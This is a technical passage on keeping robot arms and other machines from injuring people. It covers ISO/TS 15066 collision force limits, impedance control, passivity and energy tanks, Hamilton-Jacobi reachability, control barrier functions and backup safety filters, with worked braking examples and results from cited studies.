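The model uses a single value for the robot's mass, but the effective mass of an arm with several joints depends on its posture and on the direction of the blow. ISO/TS 15066 allows a simpler estimate. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives it as half the mass of the moving parts plus the mass of the load. An arm with 20 kg of moving parts and an empty gripper would count as 10 kg in every posture.

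Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) checked this in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* by driving two commercial arms, a UR10e and a KUKA LBR iiwa, down onto a device that measures impacts. The force varied by more than 100% across the workspace and was highest near the robot's base and at low heights. In the model, doubling the force at a given speed requires four times the reduced mass, so a formula with one fixed robot mass can't reproduce this variation.

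Svarny and colleagues found that the ISO formulas sometimes overestimated the force, which only makes the robot slower than necessary, and sometimes underestimated it, which can allow a dangerous speed. They instead fitted a model that predicts the force from the arm's speed, its height and its distance from the base, and showed that a limited number of measurements is enough to train it. The model is valid for the robot and setup used in those measurements, so another robot would need its own.

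The tissue stiffness is also uncertain. In pendulum tests by Behrens and Pliske, a narrow probe pressed the breastbone in by 10 mm on average, with an average peak force of 51 N. That corresponds to about 5 N/mm, compared with the assumed 25 N/mm. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a narrow probe sinks in more easily than a blunt tool. But if the tissue is softer than assumed, a given blow would produce less force, which could partly offset a force limit that is too high.

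Because of these uncertainties, integrators need to measure the forces on the finished installation rather than rely on the formula alone. Fraunhofer IFF's *Human-Robot Collaboration* describes a common test method, ISO/PAS 5672, published in 2023. The method makes measurements more comparable, but each test covers only the postures, speeds and tools chosen for it.

### An arm that behaves like a spring

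A speed limit deals with accidental collisions, but many jobs also need sustained contact, such as when a robot wipes a table or a worker guides the arm by hand. A controller that only tracks position is poorly suited to these jobs because it may push harder and harder against anything that keeps the tool from its target.

Impedance control makes the arm behave like a spring and a damper. The controller sets the force, not the position:

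force = stiffness × distance to the target − damping × speed.

The controller in the first section, which drove the example arm into the person, was of this kind. It had a stiffness of 19.6 N/m and a damping of 14 N per m/s, with a moving mass of 10 kg. If something blocks the tool 10 cm short of its target, the arm presses on it with a steady 2 N. An arm with stronger motors and a stiffness of 2,000 N/m would press with 200 N, which is more than the chest's clamping limit. The designer can therefore limit a lasting push by limiting the stiffness and how far beyond the surface the target may lie.

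*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) combines the ISO limits with a variable impedance controller for robots that a worker guides by hand.

### Passivity

A robot that moves smoothly in free space can become unstable when it touches something. If its controller is badly designed, it may bounce off a hard surface, return with more energy and bounce harder each time. Engineers can't test every surface, but they can use an argument about energy to rule out this instability.

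The example arm's stored energy V is its kinetic energy plus the energy in its imaginary spring. In the first section V changed at the rate −14v². If a person pushes on the tool with force F in the direction it is moving, the rate becomes

dV/dt = Fv − 14v².

The term Fv is the power the person puts in. The arm's stored energy can never rise faster than that, so the arm cannot give out more energy than it had at the start plus whatever others put in. A system with this property is called passive.

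Now let the arm touch an object that is also passive, such as a table or a sponge, with stored energy W. Whatever power leaves one of them enters the other, so the two Fv terms cancel and

d(V + W)/dt ≤ 0.

The total energy cannot grow, so the bouncing cannot grow either. This argument doesn't depend on how hard or heavy the object is, which is useful for a robot that may touch almost anything. However, it assumes that the software actually produces the spring force in the equation. If measurements arrive late, the controller responds to where the tool used to be and can add energy. People aren't strictly passive either, since their muscles can supply energy.

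Passivity does not limit peak force. During the 1 m move in the first section, the arm's motors never pushed with more than 20 N. If someone had stepped in front of it at its fastest point, 0.76 m/s, the blow to the chest would still have reached about 340 N, above the 280 N limit. The arm would have been passive throughout, because all the energy in the blow was stored in the spring at the start of the move.

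### Energy tanks and learned policies

The proof of passivity also assumes constant stiffness, but some learned policies vary it during a task so that the robot can be stiff while inserting a part and compliant near a person. *Learning Variable Impedance Skills from Demonstrations with Passivity Guarantee* (2023) presents a method for learning such behaviour from human demonstrations and warns that varying the stiffness can make physical interaction unstable.

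When a worker holds the example arm 25 cm from its target, the arm's spring stores 0.61 joules. If the policy then makes the spring four times as stiff, the stored energy rises to 2.45 joules, although the worker has done no more work. A policy that softens the spring whenever the worker pushes the tool away and stiffens it whenever the tool returns adds energy on every swing, so the movements can grow even if each stiffness would have been safe if held constant.

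An energy tank prevents this by keeping an energy budget, stored as a number in the controller's software. Energy that the damper removes from the motion can refill the tank, and any action that adds energy to the motion, such as stiffening a stretched spring, drains it. When the tank is empty, the controller reduces or refuses such actions. The method does not depend on how the policy works. *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (2023) treats a trained policy as an arbitrary controller and adds the tank afterwards.

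Someone still has to decide how much energy to put in the tank. *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* runs the trained policy without the tank in several trials, measures the most energy it uses, and fills the tank with slightly more than that. The robot can then do its task as before, and it is formally passive. But any finite energy budget makes a robot passive in this sense, even a budget large enough to injure someone.

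The example arm needs 2.9 joules to reach 0.76 m/s in its 1 m move, so a tank filled for the task would permit the 340 N blow. To respect the chest limit, the arm's kinetic energy must stay below 1.96 joules, its energy at 0.63 m/s. If the arm starts from rest with only that much energy in the tank, no command from the policy can make it exceed that speed unless gravity or a person adds energy. This makes the robot slower, and it may stall if friction uses up the energy before the task is done. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) starts from the safety limit and uses a tank to enforce the ISO constraint on speed.

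The rate at which energy leaves the tank also matters, because a robot might release in an instant the energy meant to last the whole task. *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (2025) notes that the flow of energy between controller and robot must be limited, in addition to keeping the tank's level within bounds. It applies both conditions while the policy learns and when the robot uses it.

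The energy limit also depends on the tool. If the example arm swaps its blunt gripper for the 5 mm tip, the energy it may transfer to a person's chest falls from 1.96 joules to 0.09 joules. The controller can adjust the energy tank for this only if it can identify the attached tool.

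## Computing the states from which a robot can stay safe

Once designers have chosen the limits, they know which states violate a limit. They still need to know from which states the robot can stay within all the limits. The arm in the first section, 0.2 m from a person and moving toward them at 1 m/s, had violated no limit but could no longer avoid a collision.

### The braking condition

Let p be the distance from the tool to a person who stands still, v the closing speed, and a the hardest braking available. The tool takes v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed during that time is v/2, so it travels v²/(2a), and it stops short of the person only if

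p ≥ v²/(2a).

Moving at 1 m/s and braking at 2 m/s², the arm needs 0.25 m to stop, or 0.35 m including the reaction time. At half that speed, the braking distance is a quarter as long, about 6 cm.

The delay also means that distance and speed no longer determine what happens next, because the arm keeps following its old command until the brakes act. At a steady 0.5 m/s, the arm needs 0.11 m to stop. If it is moving at 0.5 m/s but accelerating at 2 m/s² when the controller decides to brake, it reaches 0.7 m/s before the brakes act and needs 0.18 m. The state must therefore also include commands already sent that have yet to take effect. To keep the mathematics simple, the calculations below ignore the delay unless stated otherwise.

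### The largest safe set

A controlled-invariant set is a set of states that the robot's commands can keep it inside. Some are easy to find, such as the states in which the arm is at rest, but a robot confined to those states can do no work. Designers therefore look for the largest controlled-invariant set within the limits, which control theorists call the viability kernel. From any state outside the kernel, no controller can keep the robot within its limits indefinitely.

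For the arm, one can plot this set with distance p on the horizontal axis and closing speed v on the vertical axis. The constraint set is everything to the right of p = 0 and below v = 1 m/s. The braking condition adds a curve that starts at the origin, rises steeply, then flattens, and meets the speed limit at p = 0.25 m. Kim gives the region on the safe side of this curve as the classical answer for a system with these dynamics. The states between the curve and the vertical axis break no limit yet but lead to a collision whatever the controller does. They take up about 8% of the area from 0 to 1 m and 0 to 1 m/s.

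Well inside the kernel, the controller may choose any command. On the curve, it must brake fully, which moves the state along the curve until the arm stops at the person's surface. With any weaker braking, the state crosses the curve.

Adding a speed cap of 0.2 m/s to the braking condition gives a much smaller controlled-invariant set. The arm can stay inside this set by braking, but the cap rules out most of the speeds at which the arm could do useful work.

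### Treating the disturbance as an opponent

The braking condition has a simple formula because the arm moves in a straight line. There is usually no such formula for a robot whose joints affect one another. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a general method for computing the safe set numerically. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a game in which one player chooses the robot's commands to try to avoid failure, while the other chooses disturbances, such as gusts or weak brakes, to try to cause it.

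The opponent may choose a disturbance based on the robot's current command, but can't foresee later commands. The game covers every disturbance within the stated bounds, including whichever one happens to be worst for the chosen command, even though real wind doesn't react to a controller.

The designer first defines a margin g(x), which is positive when the state x breaks no limit and negative when it breaks one. For the arm, g can simply be the distance p. The value V(x) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have, starting from x, if both players choose as well as they can. A computer finds it by working backward from the end of a chosen period. At the last step, V equals g. At each earlier step k,

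V_k(x) = min{ g(x), max_u min_w V_{k+1}(f(x, u, w)) },

where u is the command, w is the disturbance and f gives the next state. The formula compares the margin now with the best margin the robot can secure from the next step onward, and keeps the smaller of the two.

For the arm at 0.2 m and 1 m/s, with no disturbance, the value changes as the period grows:

| Period considered | Smallest margin under full braking |
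|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.20 m |
| 0.1 s | 0.11 m |
| 0.2 s | 0.04 m |
| 0.3 s | −0.01 m |
| 0.4 s | −0.04 m |
| 0.5 s or more | −0.05 m |

A designer who looked only 0.2 s ahead would wrongly call this state safe. The arm has stopped after 0.5 s, so looking further ahead does not change the result. Hsu and colleagues report that the calculation typically stops changing after finitely many steps. The final value for an approaching arm is V = p − v²/(2a), and requiring V to be at least zero gives the braking condition again.

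The safe set consists of all states where V is zero or more. The calculation also gives the best escape command, which is the u that maximizes the worst possible next value. For the approaching arm, this is always full braking.

In continuous time, the same game leads to a partial differential equation:

min{ ∂V/∂t + max_u min_w ∇V · f(x, u, w), g(x) − V } = 0, with V = g at the final time.

Here f is the rate at which the state changes, and ∇V describes how V varies with each state variable. For the arm, the term with ∇V is −v − vu/a. Full braking, u = −a, makes this term zero, which is consistent with the state moving along the curve.

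If the opponent is a person walking at up to 1.6 m/s, failure can't be defined as any contact. The arm can't retreat faster than 1 m/s, so the person can always walk into it, and no state would be safe. If only contact with a moving arm counts as failure, the arm must stop before the person can reach it. When the arm is moving at top speed, this requires the 1.31 m separation distance from the second section.

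### What the calculation costs

The computer has to store V for every state on a grid. With 100 points per state variable, the grid for the arm's two variables has 10,000 cells. A grid for six variables has 10¹² cells, which take up 4 terabytes at four bytes each. A factory arm with six joints has twelve variables, six angles and six speeds, and would need 10²⁴ cells. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit for general systems at six variables.

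A solution computed on a grid also has numerical errors, both at the grid points and between them. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) point out in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* that it is hard to predict how fine the grid must be. The theory's safety guarantee applies to the exact solution, so a designer who uses a grid still needs some margin for these errors.

### Smaller sets that keep the guarantee

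One alternative is to describe the safe set with a polynomial. A sum of squares can never be negative, so if a computer can write the required safety conditions as sums of squares, it has proved them for every state. Kim notes that this method gives inner approximations of the safe set. The safety guarantee still holds because these approximations contain only safe states, though they may leave out many safe ones.

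Another is to split the system. If six variables formed three independent pairs, three grids of 10,000 cells would replace one of 10¹² cells. Robots rarely divide into independent parts, but Bansal and colleagues describe a way to split some systems exactly even when their parts share variables or commands. They report results for quadrotors (drones with four rotors) with six and ten state variables. Where an exact split is impossible, the designer can treat the variables that link the parts as disturbances controlled by the opponent. The guarantee still holds because this only makes the opponent stronger, but the safe set shrinks.

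Designers can also choose a backup manoeuvre that ends in a state known to be safe, such as braking to a standstill, and accept only states from which it works under every allowed disturbance. Hsu and colleagues explain that the robot can check this while it runs by simulating the manoeuvre from its present state, so it needs no grid over all states. The guarantee holds if the simulation covers all the allowed disturbances. The size of the set of accepted states depends on the manoeuvre. With hard braking, the set is the example arm's whole viability kernel, but a backup that brakes at only 1 m/s² needs 0.5 m to stop from top speed instead of 0.25 m.

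Hsu and colleagues apply this idea to a mobile robot in an unmapped building. The robot may move only if it could still stop within the space its sensors have already found to be free. This lets it explore without risking a collision, provided that its own motion is predictable and nothing in the building moves. The second assumption fails if a person steps into space already marked as free.

To check a manoeuvre under many disturbances, software computes a forward reachable set, which contains every state the robot might reach. This set usually can't be computed exactly, so the software computes a larger one that is guaranteed to contain it. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) does this for systems that include neural networks and have up to 72 dimensions, and reports tests on manipulation and quadrotor tasks. The guarantee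 covers only the plan being checked, so it doesn't identify all the states from which another plan would be safe.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, applies the same braking argument to cars. A car must stay far enough behind the one in front to stop in time if that car brakes as hard as one can reasonably expect. As with the arm, the rule allows for the following car speeding up during its reaction time. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, and the follower takes 0.5 s to react, during which it accelerates at 3 m/s². If it then brakes at 4 m/s² and the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², it needs a gap of 43 m. The result depends heavily on such assumptions. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, sets out which assumptions about other road users a safety model has to consider, but it does not set their values or require Responsibility-Sensitive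 Safety.

### Neural approximations

A neural network can represent V without a grid. DeepReach, a 2021 method that much of this work builds on, trains a network that takes a state and a time and returns a value. During training, the computer picks states and times at random, measures how much the network's output violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation there, and adjusts the network to reduce the error.

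The computer's choice of states makes a large difference. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Park and Tu, 2026) takes them from simulated motions in which the robot and the opponent both follow the network's current estimate of their best choices. The paper compares this method with an earlier version of DeepReach that also learns from approximate solutions computed by a planner. The table gives the relative error in V for cases where the true V is known. It also gives the overlap between the predicted safe set and the states that proved safe in simulation, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

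| System | State variables | Error, Park and Tu | Error, earlier method | Overlap, Park and Tu | Overlap, earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone moving up and down | 2 | 0.050 | 0.102 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pursuit of one vehicle by another | 3 | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Small racing car | 7 | not known | not known | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Quadrotor | 13 | not known | not known | 0.95 | 0.99 |
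| Artificial test problem | 40 | 0.098 | 0.568 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The 40-variable result involves far more variables than any grid can handle, but the racing car shows that the number of variables isn't the only difficulty. Park and Tu suspect that the car's equations are so sensitive at high speed that the simulated motions drift from the real ones and the network trains on the wrong states.

None of these networks is guaranteed to identify safe states correctly. A low average error doesn't rule out a large error at a particular state, and even a small error near the edge of the safe set can make a dangerous state appear safe. Researchers have tried to provide some assurance by testing the networks or proving bounds on their errors.

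In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) draw random states from the set the network classifies as safe and simulate the robot from each one. They use the number of failures to calculate an upper bound on the unsafe fraction of the set. In a problem with three vehicles and nine state variables, they could assure a set with a volume of 0.56 at a safety level of 99.999%. Lowering the safety level to 99.974% raised the volume to 0.81.

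The guarantee is now probabilistic and applies to states drawn at random from the set. A robot that starts each shift from the same unsafe state would fail every time, even if unsafe states made up only 0.026% of the set. The extra volume also came with a 26-fold rise in the permitted unsafe fraction.

Solanki and colleagues instead prove an error bound that holds at every state. They train a network, then run a program that searches for a state where the error exceeds a chosen bound. If the program proves that there is none, the true value lies within that bound of the network's output. They tested this on the double integrator, which has the same dynamics as the example arm. With just 16 neurons, the smallest bound they could prove was 0.243, and the check took 5,537 seconds, about an hour and a half. If the error bound on V for the arm were 0.243 m, the designer would have to add 24 cm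 to the required distance, nearly doubling the 25 cm the arm needs to brake.

More recent work certifies the safe set directly, without bounding the error in V. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) train a network to mark out a set, and a verifier then checks that every state in it respects the limits and leads to another state in the set. They did this for systems with two to six state variables. For a simulated three-joint arm that has to avoid a wall, the certified set covered about 70% of the states from which the backup controller stayed safe in simulation, compared with 49% for an earlier training method. Coverage was 97% for a pendulum and 45% for a pole balanced on a cart.

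This proof is about a second neural network that imitates how the robot moves under its backup controller. It applies to the robot only if the imitation is exact throughout the certified set, although Clement and colleagues note that an added margin could absorb small errors. They also tested the method on a model racing car with four state variables. In five simulated runs, the car hit an obstacle every time without protection and never with it. The protected car also braked whenever its predicted state fell outside the certified set, so the set alone may not account for the result.

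When V is smooth, it can serve as a control barrier function, which lets a controller compute gentler corrections than full braking. Some researchers also compute reachability on a neural network's learned internal states, to handle hazards that can't be expressed as a distance.

### When the assumptions fail

Model errors enter these calculations as disturbances of limited size, just as wind and worn brakes do, and the designer has to choose the limit. If it is too small, the guarantee won't cover the real robot, and if it is too large, the safe set shrinks until the robot can hardly work. In the second section, a part 6.7 kg heavier than expected reduced the example arm's braking to 1.2 m/s². A safe set that allows for this requires 0.42 m to stop from top speed instead of 0.25 m.

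If the designer doesn't allow for it, the arm starts braking 0.25 m from the person, exactly the calculated stopping distance, and hits them at 0.63 m/s. This exceeds the 0.52 m/s at which the arm may strike someone's chest when carrying the heavier part. Even if the brakes deliver 1.9 m/s², just 5% less than expected, the arm still hits the person at 0.22 m/s. It keeps only 5% of its kinetic energy, but because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, it keeps 22% of its original speed.

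Errors in the measured state can do as much harm as errors in the model. Standard Hamilton-Jacobi reachability assumes that the controller knows the state exactly, but a real robot estimates it from noisy sensors. In *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, Paudel and Borquez (2026) simulated safety filters that ignore this difference. A quadrotor flying toward an obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m, with a position estimate typically off by about 15 cm in each direction, crashed in 70.8% of 2,000 runs. In a similar test, a car crashed in 61.3% of runs. Both filters stepped in too late because the estimated states were still safe when the true states no longer were.

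Paudel and Borquez address this by adding the uncertainty of the estimate to the state and letting the opponent choose the measurement errors, within bounds. The unsafe set then grows when the estimate is less certain. This increases the quadrotor's state from six variables to nine, so they use a neural network to compute V. In their most cautious setting, neither vehicle crashed in 2,000 runs. A large fixed margin also prevented every crash, but it kept the quadrotor 0.79 m from the obstacle on average, compared with 0.49 m for their method.

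In that setting, the theorem behind the method guarantees at least a 98.9% probability that the robot is safe at any one moment, not over a whole run, so the guarantee is weaker than these results might suggest. The theorem also assumes that the robot correctly quantifies the uncertainty in its estimate and that the computed V is correct, which nobody has proved for the neural network.

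## Correcting unsafe commands while the robot runs

A safety filter checks each command from the robot's ordinary controller, often many times a second. If carrying out a command would leave the robot unable to stay within its limits, the filter replaces the command with a safe one, usually the one closest to the original.

Hsu and colleagues show that every safety filter relies on a fallback, a way of acting that would keep the robot safe from its current state onward. For the example arm, the fallback is full braking. The filter lets a command through only if the fallback will still work afterwards. So if the fallback works when the robot starts, it will work at every later step, whatever the controller proposes, though the robot may never have to use it.

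### Control barrier functions

Many filters measure the robot's remaining room with a control barrier function, usually written h. This function of the state is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. In every safe state, at least one permitted command must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh.

The gain γ sets how quickly the robot may approach the edge. With a gain of 2 per second, h may fall at up to 0.2 m/s when h is 0.10 m, and at up to 0.1 m/s when h is 0.05 m. At the edge, h must not fall at all. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) generalizes γh to any increasing function of h that is zero when h = 0. An earlier version of the inequality did not let h fall anywhere in the set, so an arm that had backed away from a person could never approach again.

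By the main theorem, a controller keeps the robot in the safe set permanently if it always satisfies the inequality, its commands don't jump when the state changes slightly, and the slope of h is not zero at the edge of the set. This holds because h can fall no faster than h(0)e^(−γt), which never reaches zero. Ames and colleagues also prove a converse. If some controller can keep the robot inside a closed and bounded set, the function h that describes the set satisfies an inequality of this kind, so the method can in principle be used for any such set.

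For the example arm and a person standing still, a suitable function is

h = p − v²/(2a),

where p is the distance to the person, v the closing speed and a the maximum braking of 2 m/s². It gives the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. Suppose the arm is moving at 1 m/s when it comes round a pillar and its sensors find a person 0.35 m away. Then h is 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10 m. It changes at the rate

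dh/dt = −v − vu/a,

where u is the commanded acceleration toward the person. With a gain of 2 per second, the inequality becomes −1 − 0.5u ≥ −0.2, so u may be at most −1.6 m/s². The filter therefore orders braking of at least 1.6 m/s². If the policy proposes speeding up, the filter replaces that command with braking at 1.6 m/s². If the policy already brakes at 1.8 m/s², the filter changes nothing.

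Full braking, u = −a, makes dh/dt zero at any speed. That satisfies the inequality whenever h is zero or more, so a permitted command always exists and this h is valid for any positive gain. The gain only determines how early the filter acts. An arm approaching at a steady 1 m/s has to start slowing at 0.75 m with a gain of 2 per second, and at 0.35 m with a gain of 10 per second.

The calculation ignores the 0.1 s reaction time, during which the arm travels 0.10 m and uses up the whole margin. Commanding full braking immediately would stop the tool just as it reached the person. A filter that starts with 1.6 m/s² and increases the braking as h shrinks brakes too late, and the tool hits the person at about 0.2 m/s.

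If the person walks toward the arm at speed w, the designer can also subtract the distance the person covers while the arm stops, which gives h = p − v²/(2a) − wv/a. Full braking again keeps h constant until the arm is at rest. With the arm at top speed and w = 1.6 m/s, h ≥ 0 requires a distance of 1.05 m. The reaction time adds the remaining 0.26 m of the 1.31 m separation distance.

### Finding the nearest safe command

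For the example arm, the command is a single number. A robot with several joints has a list of commands, and many combinations may satisfy the inequality. At each step the filter looks for the u that minimizes

‖u − u_policy‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh and the motor limits.

For most robot models, dh/dt depends linearly on the command, which makes this a quadratic program, an optimization problem that computers solve quickly. With one barrier and no motor limits, a formula gives the answer. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrates the approach on cruise control and lane keeping, with limits on the actuators.

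Finding h is harder than solving the program. Ames and colleagues describe a general method that involves choosing an evasive manoeuvre, predicting the robot's motion from its current state, and using the smallest safety margin during that motion as h. For the arm, if the manoeuvre is full braking and the margin is distance, h is p − v²/(2a). For more complicated robots, the filter has to simulate the manoeuvre and estimate how its outcome would change with each state variable, which takes a lot of computation when there are many variables.

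The theorem can also offer some protection against noise. If h satisfies the inequality outside the safe set too, a robot pushed slightly out of the set will return to it. The arm can't return this way, because h would have to rise and full braking only keeps it constant. A designer could keep some braking in reserve by calculating h as though the brakes delivered only 1.6 m/s². At top speed, the arm would then have to keep another 6 cm of distance.

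### Why distance alone is not enough

A simpler choice for the arm would be h = p, the distance itself. Its rate of change is −v, which doesn't contain the command u. The inequality then becomes v ≤ γp, which the filter can't enforce by correcting u, because no command can change the speed instantly. The command first appears in the second derivative of h, so control theorists say that this h has relative degree two.

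Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, deal with this by applying the same kind of inequality repeatedly until the command appears. For the arm, they would define

ψ = dh/dt + γh = γp − v

and require dψ/dt ≥ −γψ, which gives

u ≤ γ²p − 2γv.

The result is a high-order control barrier function. It keeps both p and ψ at zero or above, provided that both start there and the arm can always carry out the command. A larger gain lets the arm move fast closer to the person, but then requires harder braking:

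| Gain (per second) | Closest distance at which 1 m/s is allowed | Braking required there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 m | 1 m/s² |
| 2 | 0.50 m | 2 m/s² |
| 3 | 0.33 m | 3 m/s² |
| 5 | 0.20 m | 5 m/s² |

The arm can't brake harder than 2 m/s², so this barrier is valid only for gains up to 2 per second. At a gain of 5, its safe set includes an arm moving at 1 m/s toward a person 0.20 m away, but the arm needs 0.25 m to stop, so a collision is unavoidable. At a gain of 2, the barrier is valid but cautious, requiring 0.50 m at the same speed.

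High-order barriers are useful when nobody has a formula like the braking distance. Ames and colleagues describe a simulation in which DURUS, a two-legged robot, walks across stepping stones. Two barriers keep the swinging foot inside one circle and outside another, which guides it onto the next stone. Both limit the foot's position, so the motor commands appear only in the barriers' second derivatives.

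### Guarantees that assume their conclusion

Kim calls a function a candidate barrier if it is smooth and positive only in states that break no limit. It becomes a valid barrier only when someone has shown that, in every state of the claimed safe set, a command within the robot's real motor limits satisfies the inequality. For the arm, the distance p is only a candidate, while p − v²/(2a) is valid.

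Kim says that many robotics papers skip this check, and calls the resulting guarantees tautological. For example, the theorem mentioned in the first section assumes that a safe controller exists. A paper makes the same mistake less obviously when it takes a candidate barrier from the geometry of the obstacles and then cites the invariance theorem, which assumes that the barrier is valid.

Other shortcuts also fail to guarantee safety. Some developers train a policy with a penalty for approaching the limits, but the policy can still approach them if the task reward is large enough. Kim calls such systems "safety-informed". Other developers impose strict limits in an optimization problem without showing that it will always have a solution. Even a valid barrier doesn't guarantee safety if the quadratic program's output jumps between neighbouring states, because the theorem assumes there are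 no such jumps.

Experiments often miss these gaps because they use models without inertia, in which the command sets the velocity directly. A zero command stops the robot at once, so almost any reasonable rule prevents collisions with fixed obstacles. Such models are common for robot arms, whose low-level controllers track commanded joint speeds. For the example arm, the model would leave out the 0.25 m braking distance. Kim describes papers that state a theorem for robots in general and then test it on such a model, which provides no evidence for robots with inertia. Even these models are harder to keep safe around moving obstacles, because a person can approach the robot while it stands still.

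### Collisions in simulation

To show the difference, Kim simulated three robots in a 10 m by 10 m area with ten round obstacles, using 100 random trials for each setting. The robots were a disc without inertia, a three-joint arm whose commands set its joint speeds directly, and a disc with inertia that could accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s². Each ran with a barrier filter and, for comparison, with a naive rule that required only the position predicted one or two 0.01 s steps ahead to be free of obstacles.

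The two robots without inertia never collided, whichever method and gain they used. The robot with inertia collided in 87% to 93% of trials under the naive rule. At 1 m/s it needs 10 cm to stop, but the rule looked only two steps ahead, in which the robot travels about 2 cm. The optimization problem never became infeasible in these trials, so the solver gave no warning.

The high-order barrier did much better at low gains. The table gives the percentage of trials with a collision for the robot with inertia:

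| Gain (both stages) | Top speed 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s | 4 m/s | 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 31 | 33 | 32 | 30 |
| 4 | 17 | 68 | 68 | 63 | 60 |
| 5 | 50 | 80 | 82 | 77 | 74 |

The infeasibility rate was at most 8% in every setting, far below the collision rate, so engineers can't rely on solver failures to detect a bad barrier.

Kim stresses that the absence of collisions does not prove a setting is valid. A collision shows that a setting is invalid, but 100 trials without one still allow a failure rate of up to 3% at 95% confidence. The results also show that a bound calculated for motion along one line can fail for a robot steering among ten obstacles. For the example arm, the barrier is valid if the gain times the top speed is no more than the maximum braking. That rule would have allowed a gain of 4 at 1 m/s in the simulation,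 but 17% of trials with those settings ended in a collision.

### Switching to a backup and planning ahead

The simplest filter lets the policy control the robot until its next command would leave the fallback unable to keep the robot safe, and then switches to the fallback. Without delays, such a filter would let the example arm approach at full speed until it was 0.25 m from the person and then brake as hard as possible. No filter interferes less, but Hsu and colleagues warn that if the policy keeps driving the robot toward the safety limit, the robot switches rapidly between the two controllers and moves erratically. A barrier filter brakes earlier and more smoothly. Developers can also train or design the policy to take the filter into account, so that the filter intervenes less often.

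A predictive filter computes a new fallback plan at every step. It searches for a short plan that respects all the limits, ends in a known safe set, and begins with a command as close as possible to the policy's. For the arm, the plan could end with the tool at rest. The filter plans with tighter limits than the real ones to allow for disturbances. If it finds no plan, the robot can follow the rest of the previous plan, which still ends safely. The filter doesn't need a formula for h, but the robot has to solve a much larger problem at each step, which can take too long for robots with many joints.

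Filters with a fixed backup manoeuvre need less computation, but they can be overcautious. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare three of them:

- A backup control barrier function computes h by simulating the backup manoeuvre from the present state, then corrects the policy's command with a quadratic program.
- Model predictive shielding checks whether the backup would work after one more control step under the policy. If not, it switches to the backup.
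- The method called gatekeeper considers many possible switching times and looks for the longest period for which the policy can continue before the backup must take over.

In one simulated task, a robot had to get through a narrow hallway while an obstacle swept repeatedly along it at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The only refuge was a pocket at the side, and the backup manoeuvre was to go there and wait. In the other task, a car drove along a clear lane with another vehicle in the next lane, and its backup was to move to an empty lane farther over. The table gives averages over five trials:

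| Filter | Hallway: time under the policy's own command | Hallway: reached the goal | Highway: time under the policy's own command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

All three filters kept the robot safe in the hallway, but two sent it back to the pocket every time the obstacle approached. On the highway, the same two made the car change lanes although its lane was clear. Kim and colleagues explain that these filters judge a command by whether the backup would work if it started almost immediately, even when carrying on would be safe. With gatekeeper, the robot could leave the pocket as soon as a later retreat was possible. Gatekeeper's extra search took 10.9 ms per step in the hallway, compared with 1.3 ms for shielding, but running the checks in parallel cut this to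 1.3 ms.

This advantage depends on good predictions. In the hallway, the filter considered up to 10 s under the policy followed by 12 s under the backup, so it had to predict the obstacle's position up to 22 s ahead. That is possible for a simulated obstacle that moves regularly, but usually not for a person in a workshop. With a short search period, gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding.

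### When no command satisfies every constraint

A quadratic program is infeasible if no command meets all its constraints. *A Comprehensive Review on Control Barrier Functions* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to weak actuators, barriers that don't fit the robot's dynamics, and badly chosen parameters. For example, a gain of 5 is a bad choice for the high-order barrier because it can require 5 m/s² of braking from brakes that deliver 2 m/s².

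One remedy is to build the braking distance into the barrier, as with p − v²/(2a). When that is too difficult, Xiao and Belta suggest lowering the gains until the required braking stays within the limit. They tested this on a simulated car that started 100 m behind a slower one and had to stay at least 10 m away. After 20 s, a barrier with linear terms had let the car come within a millimetre of the 10 m minimum, while one with squared terms and a much smaller gain still kept it 13 m farther back than necessary. Both kept the braking within the limit, so a designer who checks only for feasibility may end up with a very cautious robot.

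Constraints can also conflict even when each is feasible on its own. Suppose the example arm's load slips out of the gripper if the arm brakes harder than 1.5 m/s². At 0.35 m and 1 m/s, the filter requires braking of at least 1.6 m/s² to protect the person, which would make the arm drop the load. The designer can avoid the conflict by calculating h with 1.5 m/s² from the start. At 0.35 m this leaves a margin of 1.7 cm, and the filter commands braking of just under 1.5 m/s², which satisfies both constraints.

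If a conflict remains, the filter needs an order of priority. Ames and colleagues let the program miss its task target, with a penalty, but never relax the safety inequality. Similarly, the arm could drop its load to protect the person, unless the falling load would be more dangerous. Zhao and colleagues also describe methods that relax the safety inequality itself, so that the program always has a solution. The robot can then leave the safe set, but the methods bring it back later.

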